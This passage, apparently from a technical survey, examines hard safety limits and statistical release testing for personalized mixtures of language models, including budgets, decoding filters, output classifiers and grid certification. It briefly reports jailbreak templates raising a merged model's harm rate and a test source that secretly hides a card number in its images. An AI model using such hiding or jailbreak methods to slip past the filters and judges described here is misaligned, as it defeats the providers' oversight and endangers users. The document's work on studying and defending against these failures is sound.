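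Normalization removes information about the severity of harm, which a safety limit depends on. Suppose six of the seven candidates are equally harmless and one is harmful. After normalization, the harmful candidate's safety score is about 2.9 points below the others, whether the harm is a rude remark or instructions for a weapon. If it is also the only candidate that suits the user's taste, its personal score is about 2.9 points above the others. It then has the highest combined score for any user whose coefficient on safety is below one half, even if the penalty for severe harm is increased.

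Relative scores also don't show when all seven candidates are harmful, and Swiss-Knife accepts whichever candidate it draws. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that this random draw sometimes lets through mildly harmful text when the model should have declined. They suggest first removing candidates above a harmfulness threshold. This would require an absolute score and still rely on a harm classifier, which can become less reliable when a system selects text to score well on it.

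## Applying a hard limit to the final output

A large enough personal reward can outweigh a penalty for harm, and a mixture can violate a limit that each of its component models meets. A provider can avoid both problems by applying a hard limit to the mixture's final output, whatever coefficients the user has chosen. How well this works depends on how accurately the provider can recognize harm and whether the system can find a harmless answer to give instead.

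### A safety budget for each response

Ji and colleagues built their system, InferenceGuard, on a *constrained Markov decision process*. This is a series of decisions with a task cost for doing the task badly and a safety cost for being unsafe, in which the total safety cost must stay within a limit. Each decision here is the choice of the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The task cost is the negative of the reward for the finished response, so it arrives only at the end, while a safety cost can arise at any token.

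The system keeps track of how much of the limit remains. If z_t is the remaining budget, c_t the safety cost of the next token, γ a discount factor just below 1 and d the starting budget, then

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

Dividing by γ makes later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. Ji and colleagues set d to 10 and γ to 0.999. With those settings, four tokens with invented costs would change the budget as follows:

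| Token | Safety cost | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10.01 |
| Second | 2 | 8.02 |
| Third | 5 | 3.02 |
| Fourth | 4 | −0.98 |

Once the budget reaches zero, the task cost becomes infinite, so the fourth token is forbidden however well it suits the user. A different fourth token with a cost of 1 would leave a budget of 2.02. The same token can be acceptable early in a response and forbidden later, because the rule depends on how much of the budget earlier tokens have used.

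No system can compare every possible response, so InferenceGuard searches a limited set of candidates. In its main tests, it generated 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best quarter, extended those, and stopped at 128 tokens. A *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, helps it evaluate unfinished text. The critic takes as input the language model's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) and the remaining budget, and predicts whether the response will stay within budget and what its final task cost will be. If the predicted chance of staying within budget is 50 percent or less, InferenceGuard assigns the candidate a prohibitive cost, in practice a large finite number.

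### What "almost surely" assumes

By the central theorem, the policy that solves this decision problem exactly has zero probability of exceeding the budget if its expected cost is finite. A response that exceeds the budget has infinite cost, so if any such response had a positive probability, the expected cost would be infinite.

The theorem doesn't depend on where the language model came from, so it covers a mixture as well as a single model, but its conditions are hard to meet.

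First, Ji and colleagues assume that safety costs are never negative. If they can be, harmless text can offset harmful text. A token with a cost of 12 would exceed a budget of 10, but if a token with a cost of −5 comes before it, about 3 of the budget remains. But their experiments use the cost model from Safe RLHF, which scores safe answers below zero, and several of the reported average costs are negative.

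The cost model must also be right, because the theorem only limits the score that this model assigns. If the model gives the pharmacist's bare dosage figure a low cost, the system may give that answer every time without exceeding its budget.

The theorem also requires a safe continuation to exist. If every continuation exhausts the budget, the expected cost is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. A provider can meet this condition by letting the system discard its draft and send a fixed refusal. Finally, the system must find the best policy, but InferenceGuard evaluates only a limited number of candidates, using a critic that can be wrong.

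### The measured safety rates

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, using Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The safety rate is the share of responses that stayed within the budget. The figures here are from the 2025 version of the work, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026).

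| Method | Alpaca safety rate | Seconds per answer | Beaver safety rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.47% | 1.1 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Best of many responses, with a penalty for cost | 52.17% | 145 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best of many responses, with the budget rule | 65.74% | 145 | 97.76% | 58 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

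The two "best of many" methods chose among 500 responses for Alpaca and 200 for Beaver. On Alpaca, the penalty produced a lower average cost than InferenceGuard without the critic (−1.27 against −0.63) but left almost half of the responses over budget, which shows that limiting the average cost does not limit the cost of each response.

The gap between "almost surely" and 91.04 percent comes mostly from the search. When no candidate passes, InferenceGuard generates a new set, avoiding the tokens that failed candidates used in the same positions. If the last permitted round also fails, it continues with the unsafe candidates. This probably happens often with Alpaca, since choosing among 500 responses still left a third of its answers over budget, which suggests that for many prompts Alpaca almost never writes an acceptable answer. Beaver writes acceptable answers much more often, so there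 is usually one for the search to find. A provider could close this part of the gap by refusing after the last failed round, which would turn roughly 9 percent of Alpaca's answers into refusals.

The 100 percent for Beaver does not mean a harm rate of zero either. The cost model that guided the search also scored the results, so the table omits any harm that this model fails to recognize. Even with no violations on the 3,400 test prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.09 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, to future work.

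A safety rate does not measure usefulness. One comparison method, which chose tokens mainly by their safety cost, kept 98.4 percent of Beaver's answers within the budget, but it earned almost no reward and its published samples are barely grammatical.

### New users and new mixtures

Changing the personal reward requires retraining only half of the critic. Ji and colleagues train the critic's two predictions on separate targets, both taken from the base model's responses. The prediction about the budget does not involve the reward, so it can be kept, but the prediction of the final task cost is specific to one reward. A provider with a fixed list of objectives could avoid training a new critic for each user by training one task cost prediction per objective and summing them, weighted by the user's coefficients. This works because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of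 the expected values.

The safety prediction is still calculated as if the base model will finish the response unaided, so a strong personal reward can make it inaccurate, as it can with any shared safety value function. InferenceGuard is less affected by this error because it checks the actual budget at the end.

A new language model is a bigger change. Weight interpolation produces a network with different hidden states for every setting, and logit mixing runs several networks at once, so a critic trained on one model's hidden states may not work with either method. The version without a critic avoids this by applying the cost model directly to the unfinished text. In the tests, removing the critic lowered the safety rate by about 3 points on Alpaca and 0.3 on Beaver.

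The mixture also affects how many candidates the search needs. If the equal mixture gives the pharmacist the harmful answer 78.7 percent of the time, the chance that all of 16 independent candidates are harmful is 2.2 percent. With components trained under a weaker penalty, the harmful-answer rate was 96.5 percent, and even 128 independent candidates would all be harmful 1 percent of the time.

### Removing tokens that lead to unsafe endings

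Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply a hard limit at every token without a budget. A classifier predicts the probability V that the base model will finish the response safely after each possible next token. The system removes every token with a V below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t\ge c\}}{\sum_{s}\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(s)\ge c\}}$$

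If the predictions are exact and at least one token always passes, the chance of a safe ending is provably at least c at every point the system can reach.

The result is stronger when the predictions are exact. V is 1 for a finished response that is safe and 0 for one that is unsafe, so no final token can complete an unsafe response. Once V is at least c, the system also always has a permitted token to choose, because V before a token is the average of its values after each possible token, and at least one of those values must therefore be c or more.

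This reasoning also holds if a personalized model chooses among the permitted tokens, as long as it gives at least one of them a positive probability. The provider could therefore use one filter for all users. In the pharmacist's case, "stop after the figure" has a V of 0, so the system removes it however strongly the user prefers brevity.

The filter can also interfere with responses that would have been safe. For a single prompt, Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens by c/(1 − c) times the odds of harm without the filter. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 5 percent for each of the pharmacist's components. For their equal mixture it exceeds 100 percent, so it places no limit on how often the filter interferes with safe responses.

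Some prediction errors affect a threshold filter less than a penalty. Suppose every prediction may be off by up to 0.1. If no token's true value lies within 0.1 of the threshold, the filter still allows and blocks the right tokens. With the same errors, a penalty that multiplies each token's probability by exp(10V) could shift as much as 46 percent of the total probability to the wrong tokens. Errors affect the filter more when many values lie near the threshold.

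Einbinder and colleagues describe how to choose the threshold from held-out safe responses when the predictions are inexact. Their method controls the rate of unnecessary interference but not the rate of missed harm. The held-out responses must come from the model in use, so each mixture would need its own calibration. Whether an unsafe response gets through ultimately depends on whether the classifier recognizes it at the last token, which is the same check an ordinary output filter performs.

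### Filtering finished responses

An output filter is the simplest hard limit. The model writes a complete response, a classifier checks it, and the system draws another response if the first one fails. Suppose the filter misses a share m of harmful responses and passes every harmless one. If the harm rate before filtering is h, the harm rate among the responses that pass is

$$h'=\frac{m\,h}{m\,h+(1-h)}$$

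The table applies this to the pharmacist's example from the earlier section on guarantees, with a filter that misses 5 percent.

| | Each component | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate before filtering | 4.7% | 78.7% |
| Harm rate among passed responses | 0.25% | 15.6% |
| Draws per accepted answer, with a perfect filter | 1.05 | 4.7 |

A provider that tested the filter on the components would measure a harm rate of 0.25 percent, while users of the mixture would face a rate of 15.6 percent. The filter divides the odds of harm by 20 in both cases, so the mixture's odds remain 74 times higher than the components'. To bring the mixture below 5 percent, the filter could miss at most 1.4 percent of harmful responses, and to match the components' 0.25 percent, at most 0.07 percent. The components' result holds for every mixture only if the filter is perfect.

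The calculation assumes that the harmful answer comes in many wordings and that 5 percent of them get past the filter on this prompt. Each redraw is therefore another chance for a harmful answer to get through. If the system instead refused after the first blocked response, only 3.9 percent of requests would end in a harmful answer, but 75 percent would end in a refusal. A limit of five draws is a compromise, though even with a perfect filter the mixture would still refuse 30 percent of the time.

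A perfect filter also leaves the user with only two answers, the full account and the referral to the leaflet, each half the time. Neither is the short expert answer the user asked for.

When a filter is imperfect, choosing the best of several responses that pass it makes harmful output much more likely. The harmful answer has the highest combined reward, so the system will pick it whenever one of its wordings passes. This happens 47 percent of the time with 16 candidates and 99 percent with 128. Sampling more candidates therefore helps when harmless answers are hard to find, but hurts when the judge misses some harmful ones. InferenceGuard can fail in the same way because it selects for task reward among the candidates that its cost model accepts.

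Real filters also block harmless answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared filters in partnership with NVIDIA and notes that some catch more unsafe content while others let more safe content through. If the filter in the example also blocked 10 percent of harmless responses, the mixture's harm rate among passed responses would rise to 17 percent. The company also notes that checking a model's output may mean holding the text back from the user. The delay is noticeable in a product that displays answers as the model writes them.

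*C-SafeGen* (2026) shortens the wait by checking a response one claim at a time. When a claim fails, the system goes back and rewrites it. A threshold sets how clearly each claim must pass. This suits harm contained in a single statement. But the pharmacist's harmful answer makes only one claim, the maximum dose, which is correct, and the harm comes from what the answer omits. A check of separate claims could pass it, so the provider would still need to check the whole response.

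A provider that buys access to someone else's model may see only finished answers. *Safety Game* addresses this case without access to the model's internals. It treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a two-player game, and solves it by linear programming for each request. But it looks for the best balance between safety and helpfulness rather than trying to rule out harmful answers altogether.

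### Limiting before or after mixing

A provider could put the filter on each component and then mix, or mix first and filter the result. For logit mixing of whole responses, the order makes no difference to a blocklist, and the same is true of an imperfect filter if every component has it. Let f(y) be the probability that the filter passes response y. Because the coefficients sum to one,

$$\prod_i\big(f(y)\,p_i(y)\big)^{w_i}=f(y)\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

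The pharmacist's mixture has a harm rate of 15.6 percent either way. But if the provider filters first and then tests the components, it measures 0.25 percent and may conclude that any mixture of them is safe.

Filtering only some components is weaker than filtering the final output. If the expert component has the filter and the brief one does not, their equal mixture gives the harmful answer 45 percent of the time, because the user's coefficient reduces the filter's effect. A perfect filter on one component would still exclude the answer through the veto described earlier, but only while that component's coefficient is above zero.

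Filtering first is also harder to build. Logit mixing needs each filtered component's next-token probabilities, which a filter on finished responses doesn't supply. To calculate them, the provider would have to multiply each token's original probability by the chance that the response passes the filter once that token is added, divided by the chance before it is added. That requires an accurate safety prediction for every component. Filtering first is impossible with weight interpolation, because the filter isn't part of the weights that the provider averages.

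Under random routing, both orders are safe, but they give different results if one component is harmful more often than the other. Suppose one component is never harmful, the other is harmful half the time, and the user assigns half of the requests to each. If each component redraws its own blocked responses, 2.4 percent of the final answers are harmful. If the system instead draws a new component after each blocked response, the rate falls to 1.6 percent, but the riskier component supplies only 34 percent of the answers instead of half.

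The order of mixing and applying the limit matters most when the limit is on average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) enforces such a limit during generation with a penalty multiplier, as Safe RLHF does in training. It finds the multiplier from a small calibration set. The pharmacist's components need a multiplier of zero, but their equal mixture needs about 4.3, so the provider would have to calibrate the multiplier for each mixture after creating it. The paper describes its token-by-token version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

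### Limits that need no judge of harm

All of these limits fail if the judge does not recognize harm. Other methods instead compare the mixture's probabilities with those of a model the provider already trusts.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), developed to reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, gives each response a budget K for moving away from a safe model. Each token uses up the logarithm of the largest ratio between the system's probability for any next token and the safe model's. Budget that one token leaves unused remains available to later ones. The total never exceeds K, so no response is more than e^K times as probable as under the safe model, and the harm rate rises by at most the same factor:

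$$h_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;e^{K}\,h_{\text{safe}}$$

This bound holds for any mixture and any definition of harm. If the safe model's harm rate is 0.1 percent, a K of 2.3 guarantees that the final output's harm rate is at most 1 percent.

The limit also reduces personalization. If a K of 2.3 is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token can become only about 1.2 percent more probable than under the safe model. In the earlier example, the user's preference for brevity raised the chance of stopping from 2 to 53 percent, which would require a budget of 3.3 for that single decision. Even if the whole budget of 2.3 were used there, the chance of stopping could rise only to 20 percent.

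For a product with a narrow subject, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) checks each finished response against a small guide model trained only on text about that subject. The system accepts a response of n tokens if the logarithm of the ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's, divided by n, is at most k. It gives up after T failed attempts. The system's probability of producing any given n-token response is therefore at most T·e^{kn} times the guide's. The guide never sees the prompt, so a user cannot manipulate it with clever wording. This could stop a pharmacy assistant from explaining how to build a weapon, whichever mixture of models generates the response. However, a bare dosage figure is ordinary pharmacy text, so the guide would probably not assign it a low probability.

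Consensus sampling can work without a single trusted model if enough of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues prove that with at most R attempts, the risk is no more than R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is the number of models that the provider assumes to be safe. In their test of harm that people can't see, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one source secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling delivered none of those images, whereas choosing a source at random would deliver one a third of the time. It declined to answer 37 percent of the time with one attempt and never with four, although a rate of zero in 30 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 12 percent.

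The two honest sources in that experiment were the same image model, so they agreed far more closely than the pharmacist's components do. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes a variant that excludes models it identifies as unsafe, and proves that this variant lets the provider control the level of risk. The pharmacist has no such model to exclude, since both components meet the limit.

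## Testing the range of preferences before release

A provider that offers weight interpolation or logit mixing has to test the mixtures, because test results for the components don't establish how a mixture behaves. The provider fixes the prompts and the judge, chooses which mixtures to try, tests them all, and lets users choose only among those that pass. It uses statistics to work out how many responses the tests need and to keep unsafe mixtures from passing by luck.

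### Fixing the test and laying the grid

Before seeing any results, the provider writes down what counts as harm, who or what judges it, and what harm rate is acceptable. It also fixes the system prompt, the sampling temperature and any output filter, so that it tests the system users will get.

The prompts should be a random sample from a population that the provider can describe, such as last month's requests on sensitive subjects. They must also be new, because a component may do unusually well on prompts that the provider used to train or select it. Each mixture answers each prompt only once, because ten answers to one prompt reveal much less about other prompts than one answer to each of ten prompts.

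With three components and preference coefficients in steps of 0.1, the grid has 66 mixtures. Three are single components, 27 combine two components, and 36 combine all three. A provider that tested only the components and their pairs would miss more than half of the grid, including the mixtures in which all three components have a strong influence.

The equal mixture is not on this grid because one third is not a multiple of 0.1. The pharmacist who values expertise, brevity and friendliness equally would therefore get an untested mixture. A grid with steps of one ninth includes the equal mixture and has only 55 points. The grid also grows quickly with the number of components, reaching 3,003 mixtures for six components at steps of 0.1.

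### How many responses each mixture needs

If the limit is a harm rate of 1 percent, a mixture exactly at the limit gives n harmless responses in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so if a mixture gives no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that that mixture's harm rate is below 1 percent.

If the provider applied this test to 66 mixtures that were all just above the limit, about three would pass by luck. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error by the number of tests. Each mixture must then pass at an error level of 0.076 percent, which takes 715 prompts without a harmful response, or 47,190 responses for the whole grid. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) proves that the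 correction works however strongly the results depend on one another, so the provider can give the same 715 prompts to every mixture.

A test that allows no harmful responses also rejects many mixtures that meet the limit. The table gives the chance that a mixture with a true harm rate of 0.2 percent, well within the limit, passes each test.

| Test | Prompts | Harmful responses allowed | Total responses | Chance of passing |
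|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture alone | 299 | 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 66 mixtures, corrected | 715 | 0 | 47,190 | 24% |
| 66 mixtures, corrected | 2,000 | 7 | 132,000 | 95% |

The figure of 47,190 is therefore a minimum. A provider that wants to keep most of its safe mixtures needs closer to 132,000 responses.

Researchers already run tests of this size. Ma and colleagues tested 120 merged models on 400 harmful requests each, for 48,000 responses in all. They wanted to compare harm rates, not to certify an upper limit. Even if no model had given a harmful response, 400 requests per model would have shown only that all 120 harm rates were below 1.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

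### Keeping the mixtures that pass

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this reasoning into a general procedure for choosing a model's settings. For each setting, the provider first assumes that the risk is above the limit, then computes a *p-value*. For a harm rate, this is the chance that a mixture exactly at the limit would give as few harmful responses as the tested one did. The procedure returns every setting whose p-value is small enough after correction, or none if all fail.

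With probability at least 95 percent, every setting in the returned set meets the limit. This guarantee suits personalization because it holds no matter how anyone chooses from the set. Users can pick the mixture they like best, and the provider can recommend the one that scored highest for helpfulness on the same prompts.

Earlier methods of this kind required the risk to move in only one direction as the setting changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop this requirement. The pharmacist's mixtures would not meet it, because their harm rate peaks between the two components. The guarantee does require the test prompts to be independent draws from the same population as the prompts users will send.

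Some procedures instead control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of approved settings that break the limit. They let a provider approve more settings with the same data, but at a rate of 5 percent, a list of 60 approved settings could contain three unsafe ones on average. Many users might choose those three, so a provider should require the stricter guarantee.

### Cheaper designs

If the provider will release either the whole grid or nothing, it does not need the correction. Any unsafe mixture would have to pass its own test before the release, and the chance of that is below 5 percent. So 299 prompts per mixture are enough, or 19,734 responses in total. It makes sense to test the mixtures that seem most dangerous first, because one failure ends the test. But after a failure, the provider can't drop the failed mixture and release the rest on the same evidence, because keeping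 whichever mixtures passed requires the correction.

*Fixed sequence testing* lets the provider approve part of the grid without dividing the 5 percent level among the mixtures. Before looking at the test data, the provider lists the mixtures from most to least likely to be safe. It then tests each in order at the full 5 percent level, stops at the first failure, and approves the mixtures that passed before it. A natural order starts with the highest coefficient on a safety component and lowers it step by step.

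The method loses its advantage if the order is bad, because one early failure excludes every later mixture. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with the 5 percent divided among them. Starting from each of three components takes 408 prompts per mixture, or at most 26,928 responses. A more flexible version transfers each passing mixture's share of the permitted error to its neighbors on the grid, which makes their tests easier to pass.

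The provider can also use some of its prompts for a pilot. In *Pareto testing*, which Farzaneh and Simeone describe, the provider uses the pilot results to remove every setting that another setting beats on all objectives and to order the rest. It then runs fixed sequence testing on fresh prompts. For a personalized product, the objectives would have to include every style users can request. Otherwise the provider might discard a mixture that some users want.

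All of these tests fix the number of prompts in advance. If a provider keeps adding prompts until a mixture passes, the stated confidence no longer holds. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an alternative that lets the provider check after every response. Each mixture starts with a score of 1. For a limit of 1 percent harmful responses, one version multiplies the score by 1.005 after a harmless response and by 0.505 after a harmful one. If a mixture's true rate of harmful responses is at or above the limit, its score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

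With these numbers, a mixture that never gives a harmful response passes after 601 responses, and each harmful response adds about 137 more. For 66 mixtures at once, the score has to reach 1,320, which takes at least 1,441 responses. That is twice as many as the fixed test needs, but a mixture can still pass after a harmful response. The provider can also stop testing mixtures that are unlikely to pass, which saves the most testing when the provider needs only a few good mixtures rather than a whole grid.

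Two other papers address parts of this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, partly to guide deployment decisions. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds for a sequence of filters to keep several risks, including harmfulness, within their limits at the same time. A provider could use it to tune the filters for a mixture, but would still have to choose which mixtures to offer.

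### What can hide between grid points

A slider that moves freely gives users mixtures that nobody tested. For logit mixing, it is possible to calculate how different these can be from their tested neighbors. The calculation is simplest when the model chooses a whole response in one step, as in the pharmacist's example. Let D(y) be the difference between the two components' log-probabilities for response y, and let R be the range of D, from its lowest to its highest value. If the coefficient w on one component moves by d,

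$$e^{-dR}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{w+d}(y)}{\pi_w(y)}\;\le\;e^{dR}$$

The move multiplies each response's score by exp(dD(y)), and rescaling divides all the scores by an average of these factors. In the pharmacist's example, D is 10 for the full account, −10 for the referral and 0 for the harmful figure, so R is 20. A step of 0.1 can change a probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If a mixture has a harm rate of 1 percent, this bound guarantees only that the rate one step away is at most 7.4 percent.

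Testing the mixtures on both sides gives a much tighter bound. Any mixture between them is also a logit mixture of those two, so the bound from overlap applies with the two neighbors as its components. Neighbors on the grid agree closely. The logarithm of the sum used for rescaling is a convex function of the coefficient, and its curvature is the variance of D, which cannot exceed R²/4. It follows that the neighbors' overlap is at least exp(−d²R²/32), and therefore

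$$h_{\text{between}}\;\le\;e^{d^2R^2/32}\;\max(h_{\text{left}},\,h_{\text{right}})$$

With d = 0.1 and R = 20, the factor is only 1.13. To promise at most 1 percent everywhere between two components, the provider would test the grid points against a limit of 0.88 percent. With three components, the same reasoning gives a factor of 1.25 inside each small triangle of the grid, so the limit would be 0.80 percent.

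Real systems mix one token at a time, so the factor applies at every token. If R is 20 at each token, the bound is 12 times looser after 20 tokens. If R is only 2, the bound is 1.9 times looser after 500 tokens. Halving the grid step divides the exponent by four, so a finer grid makes the bound much tighter, but it has more points to test.

These bounds assume that the system samples its responses. With greedy search, a harmful answer can appear at coefficients between two that give harmless answers. Suppose the expert component's rewards for the full account, the referral and the bare figure are 10.5, −0.5 and 5.4, and the brief component's are 0.5, 9.5 and 5.4. If the system always picks the most probable whole response, it gives the referral when the expert coefficient is 0.4 and the full account when it is 0.5. Between 0.41 and 0.49 it gives the bare figure, which is harmful, and a test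 grid with steps of 0.1 would miss it.

Weight interpolation has no comparably simple bound. A change in one layer alters the input to the next, and multiplying the worst-case effects through a deep network gives a bound too large to be useful. The sweep by Hu and colleagues shows the practical problem. Their larger merged models' accuracy on general knowledge questions changed smoothly with the coefficient, but most of the drop in Gemma's ToxiGen score came between 0.9 and 1. Their data cannot show whether the score falls gradually between those values or suddenly at, for example, 0.99.

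The provider can avoid the problem by offering only the mixtures it tested. The slider would jump to the nearest grid point that passed, and most users probably wouldn't notice a difference of 0.05 in a coefficient. If a user wants a setting between two tested mixtures, the system can pick one of the two at random. The expected harm rate is then an average of the two tested rates, as with random routing between components.

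### Harm that a passing test can miss

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 test prompts concern self-harm, and a mixture answers seven of them harmfully but makes no other mistakes. It passes the corrected test, even though it fails on 35 percent of the self-harm prompts.

To prevent this, the provider can set a separate limit for each kind of harm. Farzaneh and Simeone show that the largest of the p-values for the separate limits is a valid p-value for testing whether a setting meets all of them, so testing several categories requires no further correction. But each category needs enough prompts. With the 14 categories of harm in Safe RLHF and 715 prompts for each, every mixture has to answer 10,010 prompts, and the grid of 66 mixtures requires 660,660 responses.

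If a provider is worried about a single prompt, the lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues may help. With them, the provider can prove that the probability of harm is above some level, even an extremely small one. The provider can reject a mixture on that basis, but still needs an upper bound on the probability of harm to pass it.

The test prompts may also differ from what users ask. Suppose one tenth of the test prompts are medical, and all of a mixture's harmful answers are to medical questions. If the overall harm rate is 1 percent, the rate on medical questions is 10 percent. If people who choose the expert setting ask medical questions 60 percent of the time, their harm rate is 6 percent. In general, if no kind of prompt is more than k times as common among users as in the test, the harm rate for users is at most k times the tested rate. A provider that knows which users choose which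 settings can test each mixture on the prompts it will probably get.

Some users also try to get around a model's safety training, and tests with direct harmful requests poorly predict how often they will succeed. Ma and colleagues merged six chat models with mathematics models at a coefficient of 0.6, and tried six public jailbreak templates on each request. The harm rate of the Gemma-2-9B merge rose from 2 percent on direct requests to 60 percent with the templates, while the Phi-4-mini merge stayed at 14 percent. Merging did not cause Gemma's weakness, since its rate with the templates was already 64 percent before the merge. But a provider that tested only direct requests would have judged the Gemma merge much safer than the Phi merge. Providers should therefore include attacks in their test sets and set a separate limit on the harm rate under attack.

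The judge can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues checked their two-judge rule against their own labels for 100 responses, and it matched 84 of them. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but slightly undercounts harm. Undercounting is the more dangerous error in a release test, so it would be safer to count a response as harmful if either judge flags it.

The provider can adjust the limit for a judge's known error rate. If the judge misses 20 percent of harmful responses, a mixture with a true harm rate of 1 percent appears to have a rate of 0.8 percent, so the provider has to test against 0.8 percent. This raises the minimum number of prompts from 715 to 895.

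Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a way to correct the judge with a small number of human labels. Suppose the judge flags 0.4 percent of 20,000 responses. On another 1,000 responses, people find nine harmful ones, and the judge flags five of those and nothing else. It therefore missed 0.4 percent of the 1,000 responses, and adding this to the original 0.4 percent gives a corrected estimate of 0.8 percent. Because the correction is based on only four missed cases, its margin of error is about 0.4 points either way. Measuring rare harm therefore still takes many human labels, even though automatic judging makes large grids practical.

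### Choosing what to offer

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how much choice the provider gives its users. The figures in the table are for a limit of 1 percent, 95 percent confidence for all the mixtures together, and no harmful responses.

| What users can choose | Models or mixtures to test | Prompts for each | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any grid point, six components | 3,003 | 1,095 | 3,288,285 |
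| Any grid point, three components | 66 | 715 | 47,190 |
| Grid points with at least 0.3 on the safety component | 36 | 655 | 23,580 |
| A menu of eight mixtures | 8 | 505 | 4,040 |
| Random routing between three components | 3 | 408 | 1,224 |

Requiring a safety component's coefficient to be at least 30 percent halves the testing and removes the mixtures that are probably the most dangerous. In logit mixing, it also stops users from weakening the safety component's partial veto too far. The minimum doesn't guarantee a low harm rate, because rescaling can make a harmful response more probable again and the safety component may not recognize every kind of harm. The provider still has to test the remaining mixtures. Users also lose some of the control they wanted.

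A short menu of mixtures takes less than a tenth as much testing as the full grid. Eight mixtures cover every combination of three either-or choices, as in Personalized Soups. With a menu this small, the provider can test each mixture on 2,000 or more prompts, add human review and set separate limits for the worst categories. A menu also works for weight interpolation, where untested settings are hardest to predict. Users lose fine adjustment, but it is unclear how many would miss it.

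Random routing requires the least testing, since testing the components covers every setting of the coefficients, but it personalizes poorly. For most products, the best compromise is probably a set of tested mixtures, with random routing between them for users whose preferences fall between them.

Each change to the components requires new tests. If the provider retrains one of three components, 55 of the 66 mixtures change, and earlier results remain valid only for the 11 that give it a coefficient of zero. Adding a fourth component enlarges the grid to 286 mixtures, of which 220 are new. The provider should reserve part of the permitted error for such changes. If it allocates 2.5 percent to the original grid and 2.5 percent to the expansion, each new mixture needs 904 prompts, for a total of 198,880 responses. The provider should use new prompts if the earlier results influenced how it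 trained the new component.
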